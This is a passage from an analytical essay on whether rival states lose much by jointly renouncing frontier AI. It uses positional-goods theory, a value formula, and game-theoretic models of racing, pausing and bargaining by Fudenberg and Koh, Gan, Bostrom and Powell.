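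If support for renouncing frontier AI rose when China also stopped, that would not show why, since even people who don't care about relative gains would welcome a lower risk of an accident in a Chinese laboratory. The researchers would need a second pair of versions in which the other developer is a friendly country, such as Britain, and respondents are told that its laboratories are just as advanced and just as risky. Safety would be the more likely reason if a British stop raised support as much as a Chinese one, while a larger increase for the Chinese stop would point to concern about relative gains.

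Such a study would need roughly 2,500 people, or about 630 in each of four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.42 between the Chinese and British effects. This assumes that answers about AI would vary as much as those in Yeung and Quek's study, which had about 210 people in each group. A matching survey in China, with the United States as the rival, would show whether people there have a similar concern. Chinese respondents would be judging a stop that leaves their country behind, so their answers might differ even if they cared about position as much as Americans do.

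## Which parts of frontier AI's value depend on being ahead

How much governments lose by stopping together depends on the technology as well as on how they feel about their rivals, because only part of frontier AI's value comes from being ahead. Economists have studied the same mix of relative and absolute value in houses, schools and jobs. They call a good positional when its value to its owner depends on what other people have.

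### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it briefly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply can't be increased much without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Hirsch's examples include Old Masters, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs. Economic growth can supply almost everyone with a washing machine but can't make everyone the head of a company. Applicants get such jobs by ranking above others in something else, such as qualifications, so when more people take degrees, applicants spend more years studying for the same number of jobs.

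The economist Robert Frank shifted the emphasis from supply to comparison. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), he asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 square feet and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. He reports that most people pick the smaller house. But when the choice is between four weeks of vacation where others have six and two weeks where others have one, most pick the four weeks. He therefore calls housing positional and vacation time nonpositional, though he accepts that people care somewhat about both amount and rank in each case.

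For *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at the Harvard School of Public Health to make a similar choice about income. Respondents could earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the lower income and the higher rank. According to extracts in *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods in the survey and vacation time was the least. Their 2005 follow-up found health and safety among the least positional.

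Frontier AI is not a positional good in Hirsch's sense, because a developer can run as many copies of a model as it has computers for. But AI can help a state compete for things in fixed supply, such as a share of an existing export market or control of a strait. A definition by Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, which Tyssedal discusses, fits this case better. They call a good positional if its value to its owners depends on their place in its distribution, and their examples include education and legal representation. A lawyer is worth less in court when the other side hires a better one. Tyssedal argues that the competition is usually for something scarce, such as a job. So if AI would benefit a country without helping it compete for something scarce, the benefit is probably absolute.

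### Why players vote for a rule they will not follow alone

In 1969 a hockey stick struck Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins in the head and injured his brain. Most professional players still went without helmets. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) quotes Newsweek's explanation that some players were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player said he didn't wear a helmet because the others didn't, but that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear them "and nobody would mind". Taipei Times (2005) reports that players almost always favour such a rule in secret ballots.

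Suppose a hockey player sees the puck slightly better without a helmet. If he alone takes his off, he gains an edge. Once everyone does, the edge is gone and they all risk head injuries. A player who then put his helmet back on alone would be at a disadvantage, which is why few did. Players give up little under a rule requiring helmets, because the edge would not have lasted.

Frank finds the same structure in an arms race. A country whose rival has more consumer goods may feel some discomfort, but one whose rival has more weapons could lose its independence. Each therefore spends more on arms and less on its citizens, and neither ends up safer. The argument requires rank to matter more in arms than in consumption. If it mattered equally in both, Frank notes, there would be no arms race, because the attraction of having more arms would exactly offset the penalty of consuming less.

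Kashdan and Klein questioned this condition in a 2006 critique of Frank's case for taxing positional spending. They called it a shaky assumption that leisure and government activities are much less positional than the things he would tax. A similar doubt applies to AI. Two states that closed their AI programmes would save what the race had cost them if they spent the money on hospitals, but not if they spent it on missiles, because they would then be in a missile race instead.

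The comparison with helmets also has a limit, because a player who puts on a helmet gives up almost nothing except an edge over other players. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) claims that universal restraint in AI "Pareto-dominates" universal acceleration, meaning that it leaves some better off and nobody worse off, because restraint preserves relative positions and the benefits of AI still accrue, with better management of the risks. The second reason holds for a slower and safer programme but not for mutual renunciation, which gives up the later benefits. Judging whether both states would still be better off therefore requires separating the part of AI's value that depends on being ahead from the part that doesn't.

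### A formula for the value of frontier AI

Let x(i) be the AI capability of state i and x(j) that of its rival j, each measured as a single number. A simple formula for what frontier AI is worth to state i is:

V = a·x(i) + s·x(j) + p·(x(i) − x(j))

The coefficient a is the value to state i of each unit of its own capability, regardless of its rival's, so a·x(i) is the absolute component. The coefficient s is the spillover benefit to state i from each unit of its rival's capability. The positional component is p times state i's capability minus its rival's, so it is positive when state i leads and negative when it trails.

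Grieco's k weights the gap between payoffs, whereas p weights the gap in capability. Using k and p together risks the double counting that follows from Powell's reading of Grieco. The formula also leaves out the danger of an accident.

To sort a benefit, it helps to ask what it is worth if only we have it, if both sides have it, and if only they have it. The table gives the answers for one unit of capability, along with two invented examples. The drug has a = 5, s = 3 and p = 0, and the weapon has a = 1, s = 0 and p = 6.

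| Who has it | Formula | Drug | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only we have it | a + p | 5 | 7 |
| Both have it | a + s | 8 | 1 |
| Only they have it | s − p | 3 | −6 |

A positional benefit loses most of its value when the rival gets it too, and it becomes a loss when only the rival has it. An absolute benefit keeps its value when the rival also has it and does no harm when only the rival does. The weapon is therefore worth more than the drug to a state that has it alone, but far less once both states have it. When both states have frontier AI, p drops out, so a joint stop forfeits a + s.

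### Sorting the benefits

The next table applies the questions to the benefits governments most often expect from AI. The entries are rough judgements, and a government with different enemies or industries might answer differently.

| Benefit | Only we have it | Both have it | Only they have it | Mostly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and science | Large gain | Large gain | Some gain, later and at a price | Absolute, with spillovers |
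| Economic growth | Large gain | Large gain | Some gain from trade, some loss of position | Absolute |
| Export markets and profits | Large gain | Small gain | Lost sales | Positional |
| Cyber defence | Safer networks | Safer networks | Our spying gets harder | Absolute |
| Cyber offence | Access to their networks | Both sides exposed | We are exposed | Positional |
| Military uses | Large gain | Little gain, or a loss | Large loss | Positional |
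| Prestige | Gain | Little gain | Loss | Positional |
| Protection against third parties | Gain | Gain | Some protection if they share it | Absolute between the two rivals |

**Medicine and science.** A patient recovers just as well if people in a rival country also have the drug. If only the rival's laboratories discover it, the patient can often still buy it. But a rival might withhold a drug in a crisis, and the biology behind a vaccine can also help someone design a weapon. Those uses are positional benefits, even though they come from the same research.

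**Economic growth.** Higher output lets people consume more whatever happens abroad, and a richer neighbour buys more of a country's exports. But governments can tax growth to pay for armies. If two rivals grow at the same rate, the military effects roughly cancel out while both populations keep the higher incomes. The value of growth is therefore mostly absolute when a rival keeps pace, and less so when the rival doesn't.

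**Export markets and profits.** A company with the only good system for some task can charge foreign customers a high price. Once a foreign company offers an equally good one, the price falls and the seller loses much of its profit. That money stays with buyers, some of whom live in the seller's own country. A finance ministry that counted only its national champion's profits would overstate the positional share of AI's value, because its citizens' use of the product is an absolute gain.

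**Cyber offence and defence.** Whether AI's ability to find software flaws brings relative or absolute gains depends on what governments do with the flaws. An AI system that finds one in a widely used program can help a spy break in or a maintainer fix it. If both states report the flaws they find, each gets safer software and better protection from criminals. If both keep them secret for later use, each can enter the other's networks, and criminals may find the same flaws.

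Some military benefits of AI don't depend on being ahead. A robot that clears mines saves soldiers' lives even if every army has one. But most of the value of a better weapon comes from the enemy not having it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reports claims that a state might upset nuclear deterrence and gain a lasting ability to get its way if it alone had "powerful AI", meaning systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Whether AI could deliver such power is disputed, but a foreign government need not be sure of it to be extremely worried. The paper describes a fear of "trampling", in which the state with powerful AI would threaten another country's survival.

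Prestige depends on being ahead, since only one state can be first. After a joint stop, the state that led on the day of the agreement could still boast of its lead, so the loss would fall on a state that had hoped to take first place later.

Two rivals may both want AI for protection against third parties, such as terrorists, fraudsters or another state. One rival's protection does not weaken the other's, so between the two the benefit is absolute. It can still depend on staying ahead of the third party. If a criminal gang keeps getting better tools, a police force that stops improving falls behind, and the rival state's promise to renounce frontier AI does not prevent that.

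### When a rival catches up

Value can move between components while the coefficients stay the same. Suppose a = 2, s = 1 and p = 3, and state i has a capability of 10.

| Rival's capability | Absolute component | Spillovers | Positional component | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 6 | 12 | 38 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| 14 | 20 | 14 | −12 | 22 |

While the rival trails, almost a third of the value state i gets comes from its lead. When the rival catches up, that part disappears, even though state i has lost no capability and receives more spillovers than before. Commercial leads in AI may be short. If Chinese companies are only six or seven months behind American ones, as ChinaTalk estimates, an American company has about that long to profit as the only supplier of a new capability.

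Position can still matter when the positional component is zero. In the middle row, either state could gain 3 for each unit by which it pulled ahead, so both have a reason to keep racing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* makes the related point that when nobody knows who will win, even today's leaders should expect to lose from an uncoordinated race.

Whether the value of an AI use depends on being ahead can also change over time. The first bank to use AI for trading earns money from slower banks. Once every bank has it, each must keep paying for it just to avoid falling behind, much as applicants in Hirsch's account need ever longer educations for the same jobs. The same could happen to governments with cyber defence. Tools that began as an advantage would become the minimum for a safe network, and a state without them would be worse off than before anyone had them.

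### A model of racing and pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) connects the value of being ahead to the choice between speed and restraint. In its model, two companies continually choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research and institutions improve at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as neither company's capability exceeds the level that safety has reached. Once the more advanced company passes that level, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits, and the risk can grow the further the company is above that level.

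Until a disaster happens, company i earns profit at the rate

exp(αA(i) − βA(j))

where A(i) is its own capability, A(j) is its rival's, and exp(z) means e, about 2.72, to the power z. The company's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β. In several of their examples α is 2 and β is 1. A company that advances one unit alone then multiplies its profit by about 7.4, and its rival's profit falls to 37% of what it was. If both advance one unit, each multiplies its profit by only 2.7.

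The expression inside the brackets has the same form as the formula for V, with α = a + p and β = p − s. Equal progress is worth α − β = a + s, so the positional component p cancels here too. Here, though, capability changes profit by a percentage instead of a fixed amount.

Suppose that both companies start exactly at the safety threshold. They can pace, which means advancing at speed g so that they never exceed it, or they can race at full speed. If they pace, profits grow at the rate g(α − β) without any risk. If they race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. With a discount rate of r, the two choices are worth, for each unit of starting profit:

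- pacing together: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- racing together: 1 / (r − (α − β) + h)

Here h is the effective hazard. The danger changes as the race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant risk per unit of time that would give racing the same value. Comparing the two denominators shows that pacing is at least as good as racing when

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra growth the companies get from racing. They should pace if the risk of losing everything is at least that large.

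In one of the paper's examples, g is 0.5, r is 3 and the effective hazard is 0.9, well above the cutoff of 0.5. Pacing, which is only a slowdown, is worth 0.40, and racing is worth about 0.345. If both companies instead stopped at the threshold for good, their profits would be safe but would never grow. By the same calculation, a permanent joint stop is worth 1/r, or about 0.333, slightly less than racing. It would be at least as good as racing only if the hazard reached α − β, which is 1 here, twice the cutoff for pacing.

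Preferring to pace together is not enough to make it happen. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither company can gain by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own. They mostly study plans that depend only on the current state of the race, and they find that the outcome depends on the hazard:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain pacing. Either one can race and secure at least the value of a joint race, whatever the other does.
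- Between that cutoff and (1 − g)α, both pacing and racing are equilibria. A company that expects its rival to slow down will slow down, and one that expects a race will race.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not. A leader would gain by spending a short time at the safe speed, even though its rival would catch up a little.

The middle case, which in the example covers hazards from 0.5 to 1, resembles the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe between states. Fudenberg and Koh also find that companies keep racing if capability is already far above the safety threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed for too long.

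Now suppose being ahead becomes more valuable, so p rises by 1 while a and s stay the same. Then α becomes 3 and β becomes 2, and equal progress is still worth 1. The lower cutoff stays at 0.5, and the upper one rises from 1 to 1.5. Joint pacing is as attractive as before, but mutual fear can keep a race going at higher levels of danger. A higher k has the same effect in Grieco's formula.

All this assumes that each company sees the other's progress at once. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can hide new models for a fixed time before deploying them. A company can then race in secret and build a lead that its rival never closes. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the other numbers as in the first example, their equation implies that pacing can be sustained only if the delay is no longer than about 0.61 units of time. After the increase in p, the limit falls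 to about 0.19. A larger positional component therefore makes it more important to see a rival's work early.

When companies can hide their progress, these results agree with Roussel and colleagues' finding that a joint pause is easier to sustain if the winner's advantage is smaller. When companies can't hide their progress, pacing remains sustainable with a larger advantage, but they can more easily get stuck in a race. Roussel and colleagues also find that states are more inclined to race when they are sure that superintelligence is possible.

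*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models firms that maximise profit, and suggests only in a footnote that the results might apply to competition between the United States and China. A state would probably value the outcomes differently. A government that cares about its citizens counts the full value of a cure for a disease, whereas a company collects only part of it. That raises the value of equal progress, and therefore the hazard needed to justify a slowdown. Such a government would also count the people a disaster might kill, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies lose only their profits. This second correction lowers the hazard needed, and for a catastrophe on the scale that worries advocates of a pause, it could easily be larger than the first.

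### Can the parts be separated and measured?

The three questions cannot identify all three coefficients. A benefit with a = 5, s = 0 and p = 0 is worth 5 if only we have it, 5 if both sides have it and nothing if only the rival has it. A benefit with a = 3, s = 2 and p = 2 has the same three values. The rival's work doesn't affect us in the first case, while in the second it helps and harms us equally. Fudenberg and Koh's model has the same ambiguity, because its two numbers, α and β, cannot determine a, s and p. The ambiguity doesn't affect a choice between continuing and stopping, because both versions give the same value in every outcome. It would matter to negotiators who wanted to ban only the harmful work, for instance by sharing medical research while restricting military systems. They would have to examine what the rival does with its AI.

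A more serious objection is that the parts may not add up. If they do, the value when only we have something plus the value when only they have it must equal the value when both do. In the earlier example, the drug passes this test with 5 + 3 = 8 and the weapon with 7 − 6 = 1. Real drugs may fail it. If laboratories in both countries would find the same cure, the second discovery adds little, and the value when both have the drug might be only 6. The formula then overstates what two states forgo by stopping together. Benefits also affect one another, as when growth pays for an army, so a government that sorts each one separately could miss their combined effect.

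Falling behind may also hurt a state more than being ahead helps it. In *Cooperation under Comparison*, a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, Stark and Kosiorowski (2026) study two people who can earn more by working together. Each person's utility is his own income minus a penalty if the other gets more, with no reward for getting more himself. Grieco's description of states as defensive positionalists suggests the same asymmetry, although his formula is symmetrical. If a = 2, s = 0 and p = 3, a state that alone has the capability gets 5 under the symmetrical formula. If there is only a penalty for trailing, it gets 2, the same as when both have the capability. A state that falls behind loses 3 either way. Governments with such preferences would fear being cheated as much as under the symmetrical formula but would have less reason to cheat, so the prospects for mutual renunciation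 would be better than that formula implies.

No one has measured a, s or p for any state. The nearest evidence concerns individuals. *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2025) estimates, from 4,934 Americans' choices between hypothetical societies, that people would give up 0.164% of their own income to lower the average income of their peers by 1%. On average, then, p is larger than s for income, though some participants would have paid to make their peers richer. With school grades, s is larger than p, because people on average preferred their peers to do better. The paper attributes this preference to the benefits of living in a more educated society.

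Critics doubt that such surveys reveal much. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on the survey's design and what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. Bottan and colleagues cite contrary evidence from behaviour, such as people being more likely to move to areas with lower average incomes. But their own results also depended on the method. When participants simply stated their own choice, they appeared to prefer being thought poorer, but when they earned a bonus for predicting the most common answer, their choices implied that people like to be thought richer. Officials asked how much they would pay to hold a rival back would have even stronger reasons to give a respectable answer.

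Governments' actions may be more informative. A government that bans the sale of advanced chips to a rival gives up revenue to slow the rival's progress. If it expected the ban to work, the revenue it was willing to lose is a rough minimum for the product of p − s and the capability it expected to deny the rival. But the government may have misjudged the effect, given in to domestic lobbying or worried about a third country that might obtain the chips. Even a good estimate would leave out a, which is likely to be the largest loss in a joint stop.

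## The cost of stopping alone and the cost of stopping together

The formula for V gives what a state would lose by stopping alone, and what it would lose if its rival also stopped. Suppose the two states have equal capability, and let x be the capability that each will add over the next few years if both continue. The systems they already have don't affect the result, because each state keeps them whether or not either stops.

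If both continue, neither pulls ahead, and each gains (a + s)x, which is the benefit of its own new systems plus the spillovers from its rival's. If one state stops alone, it still receives spillovers worth sx, but it falls behind by x, which costs it px. If both stop, neither gains anything new. Compared with a world in which both continue, the costs of stopping are therefore:

- alone: (a + s)x − (s − p)x = (a + p)x
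- together: (a + s)x − 0 = (a + s)x

Both costs include a. A state that stops alone also loses its position, p, while a state that stops jointly loses the spillovers, s, instead. The cost of stopping together is therefore lower only if p is greater than s, and it is close to zero only if a and s are both small. A large p raises the cost of stopping alone but does not lower the cost of stopping together.

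Suppose that x = 1, a = 1, s = 0.5 and p = 4. Stopping alone then costs 5 and stopping together costs 1.5. If p is 0.2 instead, stopping alone costs only 1.2, while stopping together still costs 1.5. In the second case, the state values its rival's discoveries more than it minds falling behind, so it would rather its rival carried on. Most countries are in this position with new drugs, because they develop few of their own and would be worse off if foreign laboratories closed.

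By the same formula, a state gives up as much by keeping an agreement to stop as it does by stopping alone. If its rival has already stopped, it gains (a + p)x by continuing and nothing by stopping, so it gives up (a + p)x by honouring the agreement. In the first example, each state gives up 5 by its own restraint and gets back 3.5 from its rival's, which leaves each 1.5 worse off than if both had continued. That is much less than the 5 it would lose by stopping alone, but neither state would sign unless the agreement brought some benefit that V leaves out.

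### Danger and expense

V leaves out the danger of an accident and the cost of development, and including them can turn the loss from a joint stop into a gain. In the first example, suppose that development costs each state 0.7, and that each state's expected loss from a catastrophe is 1.5 if both continue and 0.75 if only one does. If both stop, each state gives up 1.5 in benefits, saves 0.7 and avoids an expected loss of 1.5, so it comes out 0.7 ahead. If a state stops alone, it gives up 5 in benefits, saves 0.7 and reduces its expected loss by 0.75, so it is 3.55 worse off.

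How much safety a state gains by stopping alone depends on what its rival's programme does next. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a leading country and a follower six months behind it, as their systems advance from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, and to 27% if both pause. On those figures, the leader gets nearly all the safety of a 12-month joint pause by pausing alone.

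But that result assumes that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, for example by intervening against its programme. If each programme stays dangerous until it finishes, the leader's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. Even a joint 24-month pause leaves it at 79%, compared with 7% under the first assumption. Gan took the level of danger from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate.

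Companies that slow down alone face a similar problem. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three racing laboratories get through a stage of development in 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule on how much of their computing power goes to research. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk.

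### Gan's payoffs

*Agreements Have a Clock* also contains a simpler game in which two governments each choose whether to pause or advance. Each values survival at 1 and full strategic control at a further 4. If both pause or both advance, they share control equally. If only one advances and the other does not respond, the one that advances gets full control.

A catastrophe destroys everything either government values. Its probability is 0.1 if both pause, 0.2 if one advances and 0.4 if both advance. Advancing lowers a government's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2, whether or not a catastrophe follows. The table uses Gan's letters.

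| Outcome for one state | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances alone (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both advance (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses alone (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

If both states would otherwise advance, a state loses 0.4 by pausing alone and gains 1.5 if both pause. Of that gain, 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. A state that pauses alone gives up its half of the control, worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk in a race, but most of this loss is offset by 0.6 in saved development costs and 0.2 from the lower risk to its survival. A state whose rival has paused can still gain 0.7 by advancing, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

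Gan chose the national inputs as illustrations and writes that "no evidence guides" the values of survival and control. The cost of pausing alone is particularly sensitive to these inputs. A state loses 0.4 by pausing alone if control is worth 4, but it loses 1.6 if control is worth 8 and gains 0.2 if control is worth only 2. The 0.4 is therefore no evidence that a real government could stop alone and lose little.

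In Gan's game, the gain from a joint pause also rises with the value of control, from 1.5 to 2.1 when control is worth 8. A race can destroy the control that the two states would otherwise have shared, so they have more to lose by racing when they value it more. In the formula for V, p has no effect on the cost of a joint stop.

Other papers give payoffs without such a breakdown. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between two states that can race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A state that races alone gets 4, and its rival gets 0.

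They then lower the value of a joint race to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. After these changes a state gains nothing by cheating, but stopping alone is still the worst outcome. Katzke and Futerman give each state 10 for joint restraint and 1 for a joint race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to rely much on anything but the order of their numbers, so the difference between two of them doesn't measure a cost. Gan's figures are just as hypothetical, but readers can change an assumption and see how the cost changes.

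Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. With Gan's payoffs, a state that stopped first would come out ahead on average if its rival had more than about a 21% chance of following. That threshold is low, but the rival would do better by advancing, so the first state would need some reason to expect it to follow.

### When racing brings benefits of its own

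In Gan's game, developing AI can win control but doesn't cure diseases or make anyone richer, so a and s are both zero in V. A joint pause therefore gives up no absolute gains, which is a large part of why it looks so attractive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies do profit from joint progress, so a permanent joint stop requires more danger to justify than a slowdown does.

The following calculations, which are not Gan's, extend Gan's table by adding a benefit, B, for any state that advances and survives. A state has a 60% chance of surviving a joint race, so R becomes 1.0 + 0.6B. A state that advances alone has an 80% chance of surviving, so T becomes 3.2 + 0.8B. C and S stay the same if there are no spillovers and a state that stops gives up the benefit for good.

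| B | Value of a joint race | Result of stopping together | Result of stopping alone | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | +1.5 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.6 | +0.9 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | −1.9 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 3.4 | −0.9 | −2.8 | 3.9 |

Each state does equally well from a joint stop and a race when 1.0 + 0.6B = 2.5, which gives a benefit B of 2.5. This is two and a half times the value the state places on its survival apart from control. If the benefit is larger, each state would rather race, even with a 40% chance of catastrophe.

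In every row, stopping together is 1.9 better than stopping alone. The benefits of AI make both kinds of stop less attractive by the same amount, so they weaken the claim that matched restraint sacrifices little, but not the claim that it sacrifices less than stopping alone. They also make an agreement harder to keep. When B is 1, both states are still clearly better off stopping together, but each would gain twice as much by cheating as when B is zero.

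Spillovers narrow the difference between the two kinds of stop. If half of each state's benefit also reaches its rival, the break-even benefit for a joint stop falls to about 1.7, because each state gives up its rival's discoveries as well as its own. A state that stops alone still receives some of its rival's discoveries, and once B exceeds 4.75 it loses less by stopping alone than by stopping jointly. V predicts this reversal when s is greater than p.

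### A government that doubts the danger

A government that thinks AI is safe and expects large benefits from it will see even a joint stop as a large loss. Suppose it puts the probability of catastrophe at a tenth of Gan's figures, or 1% if both pause, 2% if one advances and 4% if both do. If AI brings no benefit, the gain from stopping together falls from 1.5 to 0.69. Of that 0.69, only 0.09 comes from greater safety, and the rest is saved development cost. The break-even benefit falls from 2.5 to about 0.72.

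If this government also expects a benefit of 4, it loses 3.15 by stopping together with its rival and 5.14 by stopping alone. It would lose less in a joint stop, but it would still be right to refuse one, even if it trusted the rival not to cheat.

Many researchers share such doubts. Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster such as extinction or a permanent loss of control. Roughly half or more therefore put the chance below 10%. Gan treats the 75% chance of catastrophe in the AI Futures Project's scenario as the top of a range, and also tries 25%. At 25%, a race between the two countries carries a 28% risk instead of 80%, and an agreement is worth less to both.

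A sufficiently frightened government has the opposite problem. If all of Gan's other numbers stay the same, a government loses nothing by stopping alone once the risk in a joint race reaches about 53%. Gan finds that at an 80% risk, the leader would rather stay paused than resume, even after discovering that the follower had broken the agreement. The leader's restraint would then no longer depend on whether the follower complied, so the follower could cheat without fearing a response.

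Two governments may also disagree with each other, and an agreement needs both. Suppose one accepts Gan's probabilities, the other accepts a tenth of them, and each expects a benefit of 1. The first gains 0.9 from a joint stop and the second loses 0.27. If they value money alike, the first could compensate the second and still come out ahead. But if the second expects a benefit of 4, it loses 3.15, far more than the first would pay. The first government would do better to persuade the second of the danger, or wait for evidence that will.

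### Lives lost while everyone waits

In a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent many of the 170,000 deaths that occur every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares a world that builds superintelligence with a world that waits, so the deaths he counts are a cost of stopping together, and a rival's promise to stop would not reduce them.

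His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today can expect to live another 40 years on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is now the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

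(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60, the same calculation would allow a risk of up to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as years are now, the limit would rise to 67%.

The two cases fall on opposite sides of the break-even point in the extension of Gan's game. If the 40 years that people can already expect have a survival value of 1, another 20 years are a benefit of 0.5 and another 1,360 are a benefit of 34. The break-even benefit is 2.5, or 100 extra years. With the smaller gain, a joint stop would be worthwhile even for the sceptical government, though only just. With the larger gain, a permanent stop would be a terrible choice for either government.

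A government has good reasons not to adopt this measure. Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive today and leaves the interests of future generations for other work. But a government usually wants its country to outlast its present citizens, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would end the country too. Counting that loss raises the value of survival relative to the benefits of AI. Also, not every new generation of models brings people closer to a life of 1,400 years. A state deciding whether to forgo the next few generations of models should count what those models are likely to do, plus any delay to later ones.

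The length of the stop matters at least as much. The calculations so far treat the benefit as lost for good, but a pause only postpones it. Suppose that both states resume after three years, and that Gan's 10% risk for a joint pause includes the danger of resuming. At a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom also uses, a benefit that arrives three years late is worth about 92% of what it would be worth if it arrived today.

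A joint pause then gives each state a 90% chance of 0.92B, worth 0.82B on average, whereas a race gives it a 60% chance of B. A bigger benefit now strengthens the case for pausing, because a state that pauses is more likely to survive to enjoy it. With Gan's probabilities, this holds for any pause shorter than about 14 years. Each state would still pay for development later, so it would save less than the 0.6 in Gan's example. The sceptical government already expects a 96% chance of surviving a race, so a bigger benefit strengthens its case for pausing only if the pause lasts no more than about a year.

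Bostrom's model of timing gives a similar pattern. The best delay is longer when the initial risk is higher, but it is usually less than ten years unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly until AI reaches general intelligence and then pausing briefly before full deployment. When the initial risk is low, he finds it best to launch as soon as possible, though exceptionally fast safety progress may justify waiting a couple of months.

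## When a relative gain can be turned into force

A state loses more by falling behind if a stronger rival could use force against it. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) used a simple game to tie states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face, such as how much damage a war would do to them, rather than to their preferences.

### The option to attack

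*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) presents a later model that shows how force enters the calculation. Two states, A and B, share a territory. B first proposes a new division, which A can accept, answer with a counter-offer, or reject by attacking. If A makes a counter-offer, B has the same choices, and the bargaining can continue indefinitely. Until they agree or fight, each state receives the benefits of the share it already has.

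Powell simplifies war so that the winner takes the whole territory and the loser gets nothing. Let the territory be worth 1 in each period, let q be B's present share, let f be B's chance of winning, and let c be B's cost of fighting. If B values each part of the territory equally, attacking is worth f − c to it in each period, so it is willing to fight only if

f − c > q

Suppose that the whole territory is worth 1, each state holds half of it and has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and fighting would reduce each state's payoff by 0.1. Attacking is then worth 0.4 to either state and peace is worth 0.5, so neither wants a war. If B's chance of winning rises to 70%, attacking becomes worth 0.6 to B, and B is ready to fight. But if fighting would reduce B's payoff by 0.3, attacking is again worth only 0.4, and B prefers peace despite its advantage.

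B may not have to fight to gain from its advantage. In Powell's model, bargaining never breaks down if each state knows the other's payoffs. If fighting lowers each state's payoff by 0.1 and B has a 70% chance of winning, A can remove B's reason to attack by giving up a tenth of the territory. That leaves A with 0.4, compared with an average of 0.2 from war. A long peace therefore does not show that a rival's lead is harmless.

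War becomes possible in the model when each state is uncertain how willing the other is to fight. As A weakens, it becomes more likely to accept any given demand, but B also demands more. Powell finds that, on balance, there is no risk of war while the division of territory roughly matches the balance of power, and that the risk generally rises as the two diverge. Equal power is therefore safest only if the territory is also equally divided.

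The historical studies that Powell reviews disagree about whether equal power or one state's dominance makes war less likely. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that equal power was more stable than dominance in the nineteenth century and less stable in the twentieth. If Powell is right, a study that measures power but not how satisfied states are with what they have could find either pattern. The disagreement is therefore compatible with his model but doesn't confirm it.

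### From a better deal to a better army

Powell's 1996 model keeps the balance of power fixed, so it cannot explain why a state would refuse a deal now for fear of being attacked later. A model can explain this only if gains from the deal affect the states' future strength. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1997) gives territory as an example, since a state that gains land may also gain military capability.

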